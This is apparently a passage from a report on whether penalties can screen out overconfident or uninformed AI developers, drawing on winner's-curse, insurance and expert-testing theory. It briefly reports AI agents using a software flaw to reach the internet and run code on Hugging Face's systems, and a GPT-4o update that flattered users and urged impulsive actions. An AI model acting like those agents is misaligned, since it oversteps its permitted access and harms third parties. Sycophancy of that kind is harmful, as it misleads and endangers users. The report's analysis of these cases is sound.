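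The Shuttle estimates that Feynman reported show how far apart the drop-out points can be. With $100 million at stake, an engineer who put the chance of losing the vehicle at 1 in 100 would have refused any penalty above $10 billion, while a manager who sincerely put it at 1 in 100,000 would have accepted penalties of up to $10 trillion.

The reversal doesn't always happen. A competent assessor whose system really has a 0.1% risk would sign at any penalty up to $100 billion, far above the level at which the mistaken developer would refuse. The outcome depends on how many developers have systems that safe, compared with how many merely believe they do. If 10 developers in a market correctly believe that their risk is below 0.5% and 50 others believe it wrongly, five in six of those still willing to sign at $20 billion are mistaken. A regulator is unlikely to learn these numbers in advance,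 and the mistaken share grows as the claim becomes more ambitious, because fewer systems are safe enough to meet it while a confident statement is just as easy to make.

This can happen even if no company is overconfident by temperament. Suppose five companies have systems with a true risk of 5%. They analyse them in good faith, make ordinary errors and arrive at estimates of 1%, 3%, 5%, 7% and 9%, which average out to the true figure. If the licence is worth $100 million and the penalty is $5 billion, only the company with the 1% estimate signs, and it is the one that most underestimated its risk. Economists call this the winner's curse in auctions, where bidders can only estimate what something is worth and the winner is often the one who overestimated it most.

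Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, applies the winner's curse to AI. He argues that the competitor willing to build the most powerful AI agents fastest is probably also the one that most underestimates the risks. This selection would happen before any regulator made an offer, so mistaken developers might already be common among the applicants. Trout also draws on the "unilateralist's curse", a related argument by the philosophers Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg. If many well-meaning parties can each take a step that would harm everyone, and each judges the step independently, the chance that at least one takes it by mistake rises with the number of parties. Trout supports his argument with theory and evidence from other industries, but he has no measurements of AI developers' beliefs. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial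 interest in insurance as a remedy.

### Experiments on confidence

*Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (Camerer and Lovallo, 1999) reports the best-known experiment on confidence and self-selection. Participants simultaneously decided whether to enter a market with room for a fixed number of winners. The highest-ranked entrants, up to that number, shared $50. Every other entrant lost $10, and anyone who stayed out lost nothing. If there was room for four winners and nine people entered, for example, the entrants broke even as a group. The ranking depended on chance in some rounds and on skill in a quiz or at puzzles in others.

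More people entered when the ranking depended on skill, and the entrants earned less as a result. Many expected entrants as a group to lose money but expected to make money themselves. The effect was strongest among people who had volunteered after hearing that skill at trivia would affect their pay. They seem to have overlooked that everyone else had volunteered for the same reason. A regulator who invites applications from developers confident in their safety work recruits in a similar way.

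The comparison is imperfect because people in the experiment lost money by misjudging how they ranked against others, whereas a safety claim fails because of the developer's own system, whatever its rivals do. People don't always make both mistakes together. On difficult tasks, they tend to overestimate how well they have done but overestimate other people even more, so they rank themselves too low. In later entry experiments, too many people entered contests over easy tasks and too few entered contests over hard ones. For a safety claim, the worrying mistake is overestimating one's own performance, which people still tend to do on hard tasks, and working out how an advanced AI system might fail is surely a hard task.

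Professionals can be overconfident even in their own fields. *Overconfidence in Labor Markets* (2022) cites research in which chief financial officers of large American companies predicted a range for the next year's stock market return. They were 80% sure of their ranges, but the ranges contained the actual return only 33% of the time. The paper also cites medical diagnoses that doctors made with 88% confidence but that were right only 20% of the time. A developer this badly calibrated could easily state a risk of 0.5% when the true risk was 10%. But none of these people were judging the safety of a product they had built, so a regulator can't use these figures to estimate how large the error would be in AI.

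### Overconfidence in insurance markets

Another driver in the earlier example of two car insurance policies might have a 30% chance of an accident but believe it is 5%. She would choose the cheap policy, expecting it to cost her $300 a year, but would pay $800 on average. The insurer would infer from her choice that she is a careful driver.

Sandroni and Squintani (2007), in *Overconfidence, Insurance and Paternalism*, worked out what happens to a whole market with such customers in it. To the model of Rothschild and Stiglitz they added a group who believe that their risk is low when it is high. Insurers know how large each group is but can't tell which group a given customer belongs to. Because the low-risk and overconfident customers hold the same beliefs, they make the same choices, and no menu of policies can separate them. In a competitive market both groups buy the same policy, at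 a price per unit of cover equal to their average risk:

average risk = (κ × p_H + λ × p_L) / (κ + λ)

Here κ is the share of overconfident customers in the market, λ is the share of low-risk customers, and p_H and p_L are the high and low accident probabilities. If p_L is 1%, p_H is 10% and there is one overconfident customer for every four low-risk ones, the average is 2.8%. The low-risk customers then pay almost three times what their own risk justifies. As the overconfident share grows, the price rises, and eventually both groups stop buying insurance because it looks like a bad deal.

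This result is a proof about a model and uses no data. The paper also excludes liability insurance, which covers harm to other people, so its conclusions about prices and welfare don't carry over directly to penalties for AI disasters. Its simplest step does carry over. Two parties with the same beliefs and the same stakes will respond identically to any offer, whether they are developers facing a penalty or drivers buying a policy. The careful lose something in both cases, because careful drivers help pay for other people's accidents and careful developers have to decline a penalty that overconfident ones accept.

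In Sandroni and Squintani's model, compulsory insurance can make every customer better off if none are overconfident. Once enough customers are overconfident, it always makes the low-risk ones worse off, because it taxes them to subsidise everybody else. Sandroni and Squintani proved that, in that case, no government scheme that pays for itself and relies on customers' own choices can help one of the two well-informed groups without hurting the other, unless it reduces the overconfidence itself.

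Experimental evidence on insurance is less clear-cut than the theory. Coats and Bajtelsmit (2021) measured how optimistic participants were about their own performance on a task and about other people's. Overconfidence in their own performance did not make participants less likely to buy insurance, but high optimism did, and highly optimistic participants also tended to buy too little cover. If developers resemble these participants, a company that thinks it is better than its rivals may be less of a problem than one that thinks the whole technology is safe. Trout says it is unclear whether the patterns found among individual insurance buyers apply to companies.

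### AI developers who misjudged their systems

Since 2025, AI companies have published several accounts of their own misjudgements. These cases show how a developer with plenty of expertise and evidence can come to believe that its system is safer than it is. They can't show who would have signed a claim with a penalty attached, because none of these companies had signed one.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that the company finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Before the release, the company's automated tests had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly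 off. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The company relied on the measurements rather than the expert testers' impressions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". It began withdrawing the update three days after the release.

A company in this position is more like a sincerely mistaken developer than a bluffer, because it had evidence that supported its decision. If asked beforehand how likely the company was to have to withdraw the update, its managers would presumably have given a low probability, and some of its testers a higher one.

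Anthropic made a different type of mistake with its biological weapons filters. Its analysts left the human feedback platforms out of the February 2026 report, so they never estimated the danger there. According to The Next Web, many of the outside firms that vetted the platforms' workers had no screening that could have stopped even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic worries about. Checking every item on a list carefully does not correct for one that was left off, and it is likely to make a developer more confident.

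Developers can also receive a warning and fail to act on it. In 2026, OpenAI's agents used a previously unknown flaw in a software tool to reach the internet and ran their own code on the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI as admitting that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

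We know about these cases because something went wrong and the companies then wrote about it, so they can't show how often developers are mistaken. As at NASA, people inside the same company disagreed. OpenAI's testers had doubts, but its measurements did not support them. At Anthropic, the decision to raise the rating for misalignment was "genuinely contested inside the company", according to a review by one of its models, which had access to internal messages. Senior people argued on both sides. If a company lets its most optimistic executive decide whether to sign, it will behave like a sincerely mistaken developer even when half its staff know that executive is wrong.

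### Whether a penalty would make developers check

So far the analysis has assumed that each developer's belief is fixed. Someone who favours penalties could reply that a company would surely check its own estimate more carefully before risking $15 billion. It might hire outsiders to attack the system, or listen to the testers who feel uneasy. Sincerely mistaken developers would then discover their mistakes before signing, and the penalty would work without screening anyone out.

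How much a developer should be willing to spend on checking its system's risk depends on how uncertain it is about that risk. Suppose two developers each have a licence worth $100 million, face a penalty of $15 billion, and put their risk at 0.5% on average. The first is certain that the risk is 0.5%. The second is 95% sure that the risk is zero but allows a 5% chance that it has missed something and the risk is 10%. Both would sign without investigating further. The first would pay nothing for an investigation that would reveal the true risk, because it thinks it already knows the answer. The second sees a 5% chance that the investigation would save it from a contract that loses $1.4 billion on average (an expected penalty of $1.5 billion, less the $100 million gain), so the investigation is worth up to $70 million to it.

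Raising the penalty makes the same investigation worth more to the doubtful developer. With a $5 billion penalty, it would be worth only $20 million. With a penalty of $1 billion or less, it would be worth nothing, because the developer would sign even if it knew the risk was 10%. The spread of a developer's beliefs therefore strongly affects whether it investigates, although it did not affect whether it signed. A large penalty could do real good in an industry full of developers who suspect they might be wrong, but it would not give those who are certain a reason to investigate.

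Companies respond to their own failures. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and would let problems with a model's behaviour block a release, even when the only evidence was a tester's impression. It also planned an extra trial phase with volunteers. Anthropic drew a broader lesson from its missing filters, writing that the discovery pointed to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". That kind of doubt gives a developer reason to pay for an investigation. Both companies reached these conclusions without a $15 billion penalty, but each had already seen its own safeguards or tests fail.

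Trout thinks developers can quickly correct their estimates of frequent harms, but not of rare catastrophes. OpenAI learned within three days that its update was a mistake, because many people were using it. A company that underestimates the chance of a disaster by a factor of 20 may see no sign of its error for years. Trout adds that older companies in industries that have already had catastrophes tend to handle such risks better. The AI industry is young, and when he wrote in 2025 it had not had a major accident.

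Checking can also fail because the check misses the same problem as the original estimate. Spending more on the tests OpenAI was already running in April 2025 would probably have produced more good results, since none of them measured sycophancy. A developer that responded to a large penalty by running more of the same tests would sign with even greater confidence. Some developers may also prefer not to find out whether they are wrong. Sandroni and Squintani cite theoretical work by other economists in which overconfident people strategically ignore information.

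Their own remedy is voluntary training in self-assessment. In their driving example, insurers offer a cheaper policy to anyone who completes a course, which shows some overconfident drivers their true risk and leaves everyone else's beliefs unchanged. Low-risk and overconfident drivers both enrol for the lower price, and none of them expects to learn anything. Insurers can afford that price because fewer overconfident drivers remain in the pool afterwards. If the course is cheap and effective enough, low-risk drivers gain, overconfident drivers gain on average, and high-risk drivers who know their risk lose nothing.

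A regulator might copy this by offering better terms to developers who let outsiders test how accurately they predict their own systems' behaviour. This is attractive because a company wouldn't have to suspect itself of overconfidence to take part. But Sandroni and Squintani assume that the course works on some of the people who need it. Testing predictions about common failures might teach a developer a lot about how well it judges those failures, but very little about how well it judges a disaster that has never happened.

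## How a developer who knows nothing can choose claims that survive

A developer that faces one fixed claim can only sign it or refuse. Most developers write their own safety claims, however, which helps those that know nothing about their systems. Olszewski and Sandroni proved that if the terms attract every informed expert, an expert who knows nothing can also expect to gain by picking a claim at random, whatever the truth is.

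### Ten types of failure

*Falsifiability* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) introduces the idea with an urn of coloured balls. An expert who says he has seen inside the urn must name a colour that nobody will draw, and he pays a penalty if somebody draws it.

An AI regulator could make a similar demand. Suppose everyone knows that a new system will fail in its first year in exactly one of ten ways, such as leaking customers' data or deleting a hospital's records. To get a licence worth $100 million, the developer must declare one of the ten impossible. If that type of failure then occurs, the developer pays $900 million. (The set-up and the figures are invented.)

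A developer that knows the probability of each type names the least likely one. The ten probabilities add up to 100%, so the smallest is at most 10%, and the expected penalty is at most $90 million. Every informed developer therefore signs, although the rule makes most of them call a type impossible when they know it is only unlikely.

An uninformed developer that uses worst-case evaluation will sign if it can choose its claim at random. If it simply chose to rule out a data leak, the worst possibility would be that a leak is certain, which would cost it $800 million after counting the value of the licence. The same is true of the other nine types of failure. If it instead draws one of the ten types from a hat, there is a 1 in 10 chance that it rules out the failure that is going to happen, whichever one that is. Its expected penalty is then $90 million in every case, so it expects to gain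 $10 million by signing.

Raising the penalty to $1.1 billion would turn this developer away, because drawing a slip would now cost it $110 million on average. However, an informed developer that knows all ten types to be equally likely would also decline, since it can't do better than 1 in 10 either. With n types of failure, a gain of u and a penalty of d, every informed developer signs only if

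u ≥ d/n

and the uninformed developer signs under exactly the same condition. No penalty keeps all of the informed developers and loses the uninformed one.

A regulator could ask for a bolder claim, such as that three of the ten types of failure are impossible. The three least likely types have a combined probability of at most 30%. A developer that picks three types at random will have picked the actual failure 30% of the time, so the two conditions are again identical.

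### The general theorem

In *Contracts and uncertainty*, Olszewski and Sandroni proved a version that covers almost any contract about a single event. The expert announces a probability that the event will happen. For each possible announcement, the contract sets one payment if the event happens and another if it doesn't, and the expert may receive or owe money in either case. Such contracts include any schedule of rewards and penalties that a regulator bases on the risk the developer states.

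The theorem needs exact definitions of what it means to accept:

- The informed expert knows the probability to within a small margin. He accepts if, for every probability between 0 and 1 that he might have learned, announcing it leaves him at least as well off on average as refusing. This must hold even at the least favourable probability within his margin of error, provided the margin is small enough.
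- The uninformed expert accepts if some random choice of announcements leaves him at least as well off on average as refusing, both if the event happens and if it doesn't.

According to the theorem, if an informed expert accepts a contract, an uninformed expert accepts it too. Its one technical condition is that any payment the expert makes must be larger than some fixed minimum, which can be as small as the value of the time it takes to pay.

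By tossing a coin, the uninformed expert can profit on average from the contract that appeared to separate the two experts when he had to commit to a single announcement. If he announces that the event is impossible, he receives 1.1 units of money if it doesn't happen and pays 0.4 if it does. If he announces that it is certain, he receives 1.1 if it happens and pays 0.4 if it doesn't. Other announcements have their own terms, but each also loses money under one of the two outcomes. If he tosses a fair coin to choose between "impossible" and "certain", he is equally likely to gain 1.1 or lose 0.4 whether or not the event happens, so he gains 0.35 on average without any reason to believe either claim.

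### Why a safe mixture always exists

The proof treats the contract as a game between the uninformed expert and an imaginary opponent called Nature. Nature chooses the true probability p and tries to make the expert lose. The expert chooses a mixture, meaning a list of announcements and the odds with which he will make each one. His average result is

p × A + (1 − p) × B

where A is what the mixture earns him on average if the event happens, and B is what it earns him if the event doesn't happen.

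1. Suppose that Nature has to move first and the expert sees p. He can then announce p, as an informed expert would. The informed expert accepts the contract at every probability, so this reply always leaves the expert better off than refusing. The condition on minimum payments guarantees that he is better off by at least some fixed amount.
2. Now suppose that the expert has to move first, without seeing p. The minimax theorem, which Olszewski and Sandroni use in a version that Ky Fan published in 1953, applies to games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Under conditions that this game meets, moving first costs the expert nothing as long as he can randomise. If he has a good reply to every p, he also has a single mixture that is good against all of them at once.
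3. The mixture must therefore be good when p is 1, so A is better than refusing. It must also be good when p is 0, so B is better than refusing. The expert profits on average whichever outcome occurs, and he never needed to know p.

Nature can't defeat the expert by also randomising. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) points out that a lottery over probabilities is itself a probability. If Nature tosses a coin to choose between a 0% and a 20% chance of failure, the overall chance is 10%, and an expert who knew about the coin could announce 10%.

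Randomising helps the expert because he knows the odds of his own coin or hat. He still doesn't know how likely the event is, but his average result no longer depends on that probability. Olszewski and Sandroni extended the theorem to contracts that pay over many periods, as long as the expert discounts the future and the contract sets some limit on the payments that can follow each announcement.

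### Demanding claims that evidence can refute

A regulator might respond by accepting only claims that could be clearly proved wrong. The philosopher Karl Popper held that a statement is scientific only if evidence could refute it. For example, a single black swan disproves "All swans are white". American courts have applied a similar requirement to expert witnesses since a 1993 Supreme Court ruling, to keep out "junk science".

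Olszewski and Sandroni tested this requirement in their urn paper. The expert must deliver a theory that, after any series of events, gives the probability of what will happen next and completely rules out some possible continuation. He receives a reward for delivering the theory and a penalty if anything he ruled out ever occurs.

They then made almost every assumption that could help the person testing the theory. She can collect data forever, and she can make the penalty as large and the reward as small as she likes. The expert minds a penalty in the distant future as much as one tomorrow, and he judges his prospects by the worst series of events that could occur. Even so, an expert who knows nothing can always choose theories at random in a way that leaves him better off on average than declining.

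To see how he builds such a theory, suppose that each month either contains an AI incident or doesn't. The expert divides the future into blocks of 10 months, 11 months, 12 months and so on. For each block he tosses a coin once per month to generate an exact pattern, such as incidents in months 2, 3 and 7 and in no others, and declares that this pattern will not occur. The first block has 1,024 possible patterns, so the chance that he has ruled out the real one is 1 in 1,024, whatever it turns out to be. For the second block the chance is 1 in 2,048, and it keeps halving. The chance that he is ever wrong is therefore at most

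1/1,024 + 1/2,048 + 1/4,096 + … = 1/512

At those odds, any penalty smaller than 512 times the reward is worth risking. If the penalty is a million times the reward, he can start with a block of 21 months, and his chance of ever being wrong falls below one in a million.

The developer's theory meets Popper's requirement, since there is always another pattern that would refute it, but it contains no information about the system. In the journal version, Olszewski and Sandroni (2011) conclude that if experts behave strategically, falsifiability has "no power to distinguish scientific theories from worthless theories".

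The expert in the model succeeds because he can choose which outcomes to rule out, and the tester has agreed to accept any theory that rules out something. A sensible regulator would ask about the harms it cared about, and would not license a system because its developer had ruled out incidents in months 2, 3 and 7.

### Paying developers whose claims survive

Rewards for success have the same weakness. In what Olszewski and Sandroni call a verification contract, the expert may pay something when he announces his theory, but afterwards he can only receive money, which he gets when events agree with the theory. For example, a regulator might charge a high licence fee and refund part of it for each year in which the developer's forecasts held up. Olszewski and Sandroni proved that if total payments are limited and payments in the remote future are small, an uninformed expert will accept any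 verification contract that an informed one accepts.

This is unsurprising over a single fixed period, because a refundable fee works like a penalty. Ignoring interest, a developer that deposits $900 million and gets it back unless a data leak occurs is in the same position as one that pays $900 million after a leak. The two arrangements differ only when the wait has no fixed end. Olszewski and Sandroni found a penalty contract that separates informed experts from uninformed ones in that case, but the penalty can come due after any length of time.

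They also considered an uninformed expert who could pay for research to become informed. Suppose a regulator pays a bonus to any developer whose forecast passes a test, and correct forecasts pass 95% of the time. A developer that does the research will pass that often. But a developer that chooses its forecasts at random, with the right odds, can pass very nearly as often, whatever happens. A developer that judges its options by the worst case therefore prefers to skip the research, however little it costs.

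A regulator that rewards surviving claims may therefore give developers no reason to study their systems. But the proof compares worst cases. If a contract pays more for some forecasts than others, a developer might study its system in the hope of finding that it qualifies for the better terms.

### Weather forecasters who know no meteorology

These results grew out of earlier work on forecasting. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecast a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage she forecasts. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, asked whether a forecaster could achieve this without knowing anything about the weather. She can get as close to perfect calibration as she likes on any sequence of wet and dry days if she can randomise her forecasts. Otherwise, there is always some sequence on which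 she does badly.

Calibration is an easy standard to meet. If it rains every other day, a forecaster who says 50% every day is perfectly calibrated, even though she has missed the pattern. Stricter tests can also fail to expose her. In *Any Inspection is Manipulable*, Lehrer showed that a forecaster who knows which calibration tests she will face can pass all of them together, even if the list is countably infinite.

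Foster and Vohra's later survey describes a more general result by Sandroni. If a test ends after a fixed number of observations and passes a correct forecaster with a probability of at least 95%, a forecaster who knows nothing can also pass it with a probability of at least 95%. Keeping the test secret makes no difference, because she can treat it as a random draw from the tests she might face. If each of those tests would pass a correct forecaster at least 95% of the time, so would a test drawn at random from them, and the result still applies.

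Some tests do catch uninformed forecasters. According to *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008), these tests must use the forecaster's predictions about what would follow from data that do not yet exist. To run one, a regulator would need the developer's full forecasting method, including its predictions for situations that never arise, and not just the developer's track record.

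### How far the theorem applies to AI

None of these papers is about AI. The theorem in *Contracts and uncertainty* applies to a regulator and a developer only if the offer has to attract every informed developer, developers choose their claims freely and learn nothing after signing, the regulator deals with one developer at a time, and each side can pay only a limited amount.

A regulator that issues licences doesn't need to attract every informed developer, because it has no use for those that know their systems are dangerous. In the example with ten types of failure, suppose the penalty is $2 billion. Naming a type at random then carries an expected penalty of $200 million, but the licence is worth only $100 million, so a cautious uninformed developer declines. A developer that knows one type has a probability below 5% names that type and signs. An informed developer declines only if all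 ten types have a probability above 5%, and a regulator might be content to lose such developers.

The first step of the proof fails here. If Nature makes all ten types equally likely, the expert has no profitable reply even when he knows the odds, so the minimax theorem can't give him a mixed strategy that is safe whatever Nature chooses.

A penalty can turn away some bluffers while losing only a few informed developers. The $101 million penalty on a fixed claim turned away the most pessimistic bluffers, and it would drive away only the informed developers that were almost certain to fail.

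The theorem therefore rules out only a scheme in which every competent assessor signs and reports its risk, however high, while every uninformed developer stays away. It leaves open whether a less ambitious licensing scheme can screen developers. A licensing regulator still has to deal with less cautious bluffers and sincerely mistaken developers, neither of whom needs to randomise in order to sign.

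Olszewski and Peski, in *The principal-agent approach to testing experts*, make the related objection that the 2007 model's contracts have to be profitable even for experts whose advice would not change the decision. For example, a regulator that would ban a system anyway gains little by paying the developer to report that the risk is 60%.

Olszewski and Peski require only that uninformed experts do no harm, not that they be identified. In their model, an expert gives advice repeatedly and chooses a grace period during which the decision maker can't dismiss him. After that, she dismisses him as soon as the average benefit of his advice falls below the value of his time. While he is employed, she pays him for his time plus a small share of the benefit. She does almost as well with an informed expert as she would if he were honest by nature, and at most slightly worse with an uninformed one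 than if she had never hired him.

This guarantee requires both sides to care about the distant future as much as the present. It fails if they discount the future at a fixed rate, although the decision maker can get as close to it as she likes if both sides are patient enough and she can rehire an expert she has dismissed. The guarantee also relies on averages, so a long run of good advice can make up for one bad loss, because the model limits the loss from any single decision. The scheme might suit a regulator that relies on a developer's weekly forecasts of minor faults, but a regulator worried about a catastrophe can't rely on later good advice to make up for the loss.

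Free choice of claims is the premise that a regulator can most easily remove. If the regulator writes the claim, a developer has nothing to randomise over and can only sign or decline. But a regulator writing alone could leave out the main danger. Offering a short menu of claims would reduce that risk, but would restore some of the freedom that uninformed developers need to choose claims that survive. Another drawback, which Olszewski and Sandroni acknowledge in *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests*, is that a tester who restricts which theories experts may submit might reject the true one without considering it.

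Two other premises often fail in the AI industry. Developers keep learning about their systems after release, and Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023) argue that requiring theories to be falsifiable can identify worthless ones if the informed expert can acquire more information. Several companies also build similar systems, and *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts* (2019) describes a contract that screens experts when there is more than one.

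The limit on payments almost always holds, since no company can pay more than it owns. The theorem about a single event holds without this limit, so a regulator that could impose unlimited fines would still fail to screen out uninformed developers if it required only a refutable theory.

### Whether developers would randomise

It is hard to imagine a board approving a safety claim chosen at random. Even a board that wanted to might not accept the result. Once the lottery has picked "data leak", the company is left with a single claim whose worst case is as bad as it would have been without the lottery, so a board that judges by the worst case would want to draw again. The proof, however, assumes that the expert accepts the result of his own lottery. In laboratory experiments with bets, few people who dislike unknown odds have shown a strict preference for randomising. A developer would also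 have to consider how a court would view a safety claim chosen this way.

Finding the right lottery can be difficult too, because the minimax theorem guarantees that one exists but doesn't identify it. With ten types of failure, a developer can simply draw slips of paper. For long series of forecasts, Foster and Vohra's survey describes a test that takes little computing to run, but that an uninformed forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers. No efficient way to do that on ordinary computers is known.

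Real forecasters fail tests that they could in theory pass without knowing anything. Foster and Vohra quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studied the predictions of political and economic commentators. Between 1985 and 2005, the optimists gave a 65% probability to favourable outcomes that happened only 15% of the time. The pessimists gave a 70% probability to bad outcomes that happened 12% of the time. These commentators apparently said what they believed and didn't try to game the test. A regulator that checked developers' forecasts of common events might therefore catch many developers who were sincerely mistaken. But commentators rarely lose money when they are wrong, and a developer facing a large penalty would have more reason to choose its forecasts strategically.

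Claims can also end up spread as if at random without anyone intending it. Suppose ten start-ups that know nothing about their systems each rule out a different one of the ten types of failure, because they copied their safety cases from different templates. If all ten systems then fail in the same way, only one company pays the penalty. The regulator sees nine surviving claims, all from developers that didn't understand their systems.

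### Selective claims and boilerplate

An uninformed developer can often do better than choosing a claim at random. In the urn example, it has no reason to prefer one type of failure to another, but a real list of hazards is likely to include some that hardly anyone expects. If it is common knowledge that one of the ten types has a probability of at most 1%, every developer can name that type. An uninformed developer can then sign at any penalty up to $10 billion without randomising or learning anything about its own system.

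Fund managers have profited from a similar strategy. According to Foster and Vohra, a manager can use derivatives to produce good returns for a long time while hiding the risk of a very large loss. Standard performance measures miss this risk because they assume that returns follow a normal or similar distribution. An AI developer could likewise make precise claims about frequent, minor faults, which it can count, and say nothing about rare disasters.

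Developers can also report evidence selectively. Suppose an unsafe system has a 30% chance of passing any safety test by luck. If the developer runs ten independent tests and reports only the best result, it has a 97% chance of having a pass to report. *Optimal Pre-Analysis Plans* (2022) analyses this problem for statistical studies in which the reader can't tell what the analyst left out. Under the best rules, the reader assumes the worst about any result that the analyst could have reported but didn't. A regulator that did the same would treat a missing test as a failed one, but this works only if the regulator knows which tests the developer could have run.

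Boilerplate protects a developer by committing it to very little. The sentence "our tests cannot exclude unforeseen behaviour" is true of any system, so no event could trigger a penalty for it. *Claim Validation* (2014) finds that experts can always avoid rejection if they may remain sceptical of a general claim, such as "all swans are white", however much evidence supports it. If they have to concede that a claim with enough evidence is probably true, a tester can catch the ones who know nothing.

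A regulator could refuse caveats that cover every outcome and insist on a number once the evidence is strong. Developers often have that much evidence about common faults but rarely about catastrophes, and penalising caveats about catastrophes would push honest developers to state numbers they don't believe.

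## How long a penalty can wait: rare failures and discounting

A regulator that can't check a claim about a rare disaster when the claim is made can wait to see whether the system fails. A longer wait provides better evidence because a dangerous system has more chances to fail. But developers care less about a penalty the further off it is, so a longer wait also weakens the threat.

### What a clean record is worth

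Suppose one system has a 1% chance of causing a disaster in any year and another has a 10% chance, and that what happens in one year doesn't affect the next. The safer system has a 95% chance of getting through five years without a disaster (0.99^5), and the more dangerous one has a 59% chance (0.9^5). Both will probably have a clean record, and that record favours the safer system by only 1.6 to 1. A regulator that began with no idea which system it had should now be 62% sure that it has the safer one. The record would have to stay clean for 32 years to favour the safer system by 20 to 1.

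A disaster is stronger evidence than five years without one. The dangerous system has a 41% chance of causing at least one disaster in that time, against 4.9% for the safer system, a ratio of 8.4 to 1. The regulator therefore learns most from waiting when the disaster it wanted to prevent has happened.

For records with no failures at all, statisticians use a shortcut known as the rule of three. After n independent trials without a failure, they can say with 95% confidence that the chance of failure per trial is below about 3/n. The rule comes from asking how large the probability p could be before a clean record became a 1 in 20 surprise:

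(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When p is small, the solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The Space Shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a vehicle before the Challenger accident. By the rule of three, that record supported only the conclusion that the risk was below about 1 in 8 per flight. It couldn't show whether the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 or the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 was closer to the truth.

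Supporting a claim that the risk is below 1 in 1,000 per year would take about 3,000 years without a failure. For the limit of 1 in 10 million per year that Buhl and colleagues used as an illustration, it would take 30 million years.

A trial can be a single conversation instead of a year. If a developer claims that its system leaks personal data in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations, 3,000 clean conversations support the claim, and a popular system reaches that number very quickly. Trials are harder to count for disasters. Three thousand copies of one model running for a year aren't 3,000 independent trials, because every copy has the same flaws. If nobody attempts a certain kind of attack that year, none of the copies has been tested against it.

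A longer period lets the regulator use a smaller penalty. In the earlier $100 million example, penalties between $1 billion and $10 billion separated a competent assessor with a 1% risk from a bluffer that guessed 10%. Suppose those are yearly risks and the claim runs for five years, with the licence still worth $100 million in total. The bluffer then expects a 41% chance of paying, so a penalty above $244 million deters it, while the competent assessor signs at penalties up to about $2 billion. Over 20 years, still ignoring discounting, the range is $114 million to $549 million. The highest penalty in the range is then only about five times the lowest, down from ten times in the original example, because the safer system's chance of a disaster keeps growing while the dangerous system's is already close to certain.

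### A fund manager with no skill

A clean record is even weaker evidence if someone can manufacture it. In *The Hedge Fund Game*, Foster and Young (2007) describe a hypothetical fund manager, Oz, who has no investment skill. He raises $100 million and promises to beat government bonds by at least 10 percentage points a year. He charges the customary fees of 2% of the fund each year plus 20% of any return above the benchmark.

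Oz picks an event with a 10% chance of happening within the year, such as an unusually large rise in the stock market. He sells contracts that each pay the buyer $1 million if it happens. The fair price is $100,000 each, and he sells 111 of them, which brings in about $11 million. He adds this to the fund's $100 million and puts it all into Treasury bills yielding 4%, so he can always pay what he owes. If the event doesn't happen, the contracts expire worthless, the fund grows to about $115.5 million, and his investors earn 15.5%. If it does happen, the buyers get $111 million and the investors keep about $4.5 million in interest.

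Like the system with a 10% annual risk, Oz has a 10% chance of crashing each year, so he has a 59% chance of getting through five years without a crash. His fees over the five years average more than $19 million, even after allowing for crashes. A crash would not prove that he was a fraud, because, as Foster and Young's *Hedge Fund Wizards* (2007) points out, a manager like Oz can always argue that his opinion of the odds differed from the market's.

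Foster and Young proved that an unskilled manager can imitate any record of above-benchmark returns in this way. To beat the benchmark by a factor of x, he places a fair bet that succeeds with probability 1/x and otherwise loses everything. Faking returns 5% above the benchmark for ten years therefore works with probability 1/1.05^10, or 61%. The more modest the faked performance, the longer he is likely to get away with it:

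| Faked excess return per year | Chance of surviving 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 91% | 82% |
| 5% | 78% | 61% | 38% |
| 10% | 62% | 39% | 15% |

Investors could guard against faked returns by holding back the manager's bonus until they are reasonably sure the returns were real, but *Investors Need More Hedge Fund Transparency* (Young 2008) argues that this could take too long to be practical. Even if investors deferred the bonus for ten years, a manager faking an extra 5% a year would have about a 60% chance of collecting it. Investors could also require managers to keep some of their own money in the fund, but a manager can offset losses on his share with bets elsewhere.

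Penalties look more promising, but in Foster and Young's model they drive away skilled and unskilled managers together. Suppose a manager must place $10 million in escrow (with a neutral third party) for ten years and loses it if the fund crashes. A skilled manager who can reliably beat the benchmark by 5% a year could have made about $6.3 million extra by investing that money herself, so she takes the job only if the fees exceed $6.3 million. An unskilled manager faking the same returns has a 61.4% chance of earning the fees and a 38.6% chance of losing the $10 million. He breaks even when 0.614 times the fees equals $3.86 million, and that also happens at fees of $6.3 million. In general, if F is the fee, D the deposit and X the factor by which the skilled manager beats the benchmark over the whole period, each of them takes the job only if

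F > D × (X − 1)

A deposit large enough to keep him out therefore keeps her out too.

In *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers*, Foster and Young (2010) calculate how much of the skilled managers' fees the unskilled can capture. The amount remains substantial even if investors postpone payments, claw back bonuses, or impose penalties. According to the paper, no pay scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers on their returns alone, and reforms of this kind would have to come with openness about managers' positions and strategies.

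Managers of real funds can also gain a lot from fees that they collect in good years and don't return after bad ones. *The Performance of Hedge Fund Performance Fees* (Ben-David, Birru and Rossi, 2021) found that over 22 years the effective incentive fee was around 50%, although the average contract set it at about 20%. One reason was that funds closed after losing money. A skilled manager under the same contract also keeps the fees from good years, so the gap doesn't mean the managers were faking anything.

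### How far an AI developer resembles Oz

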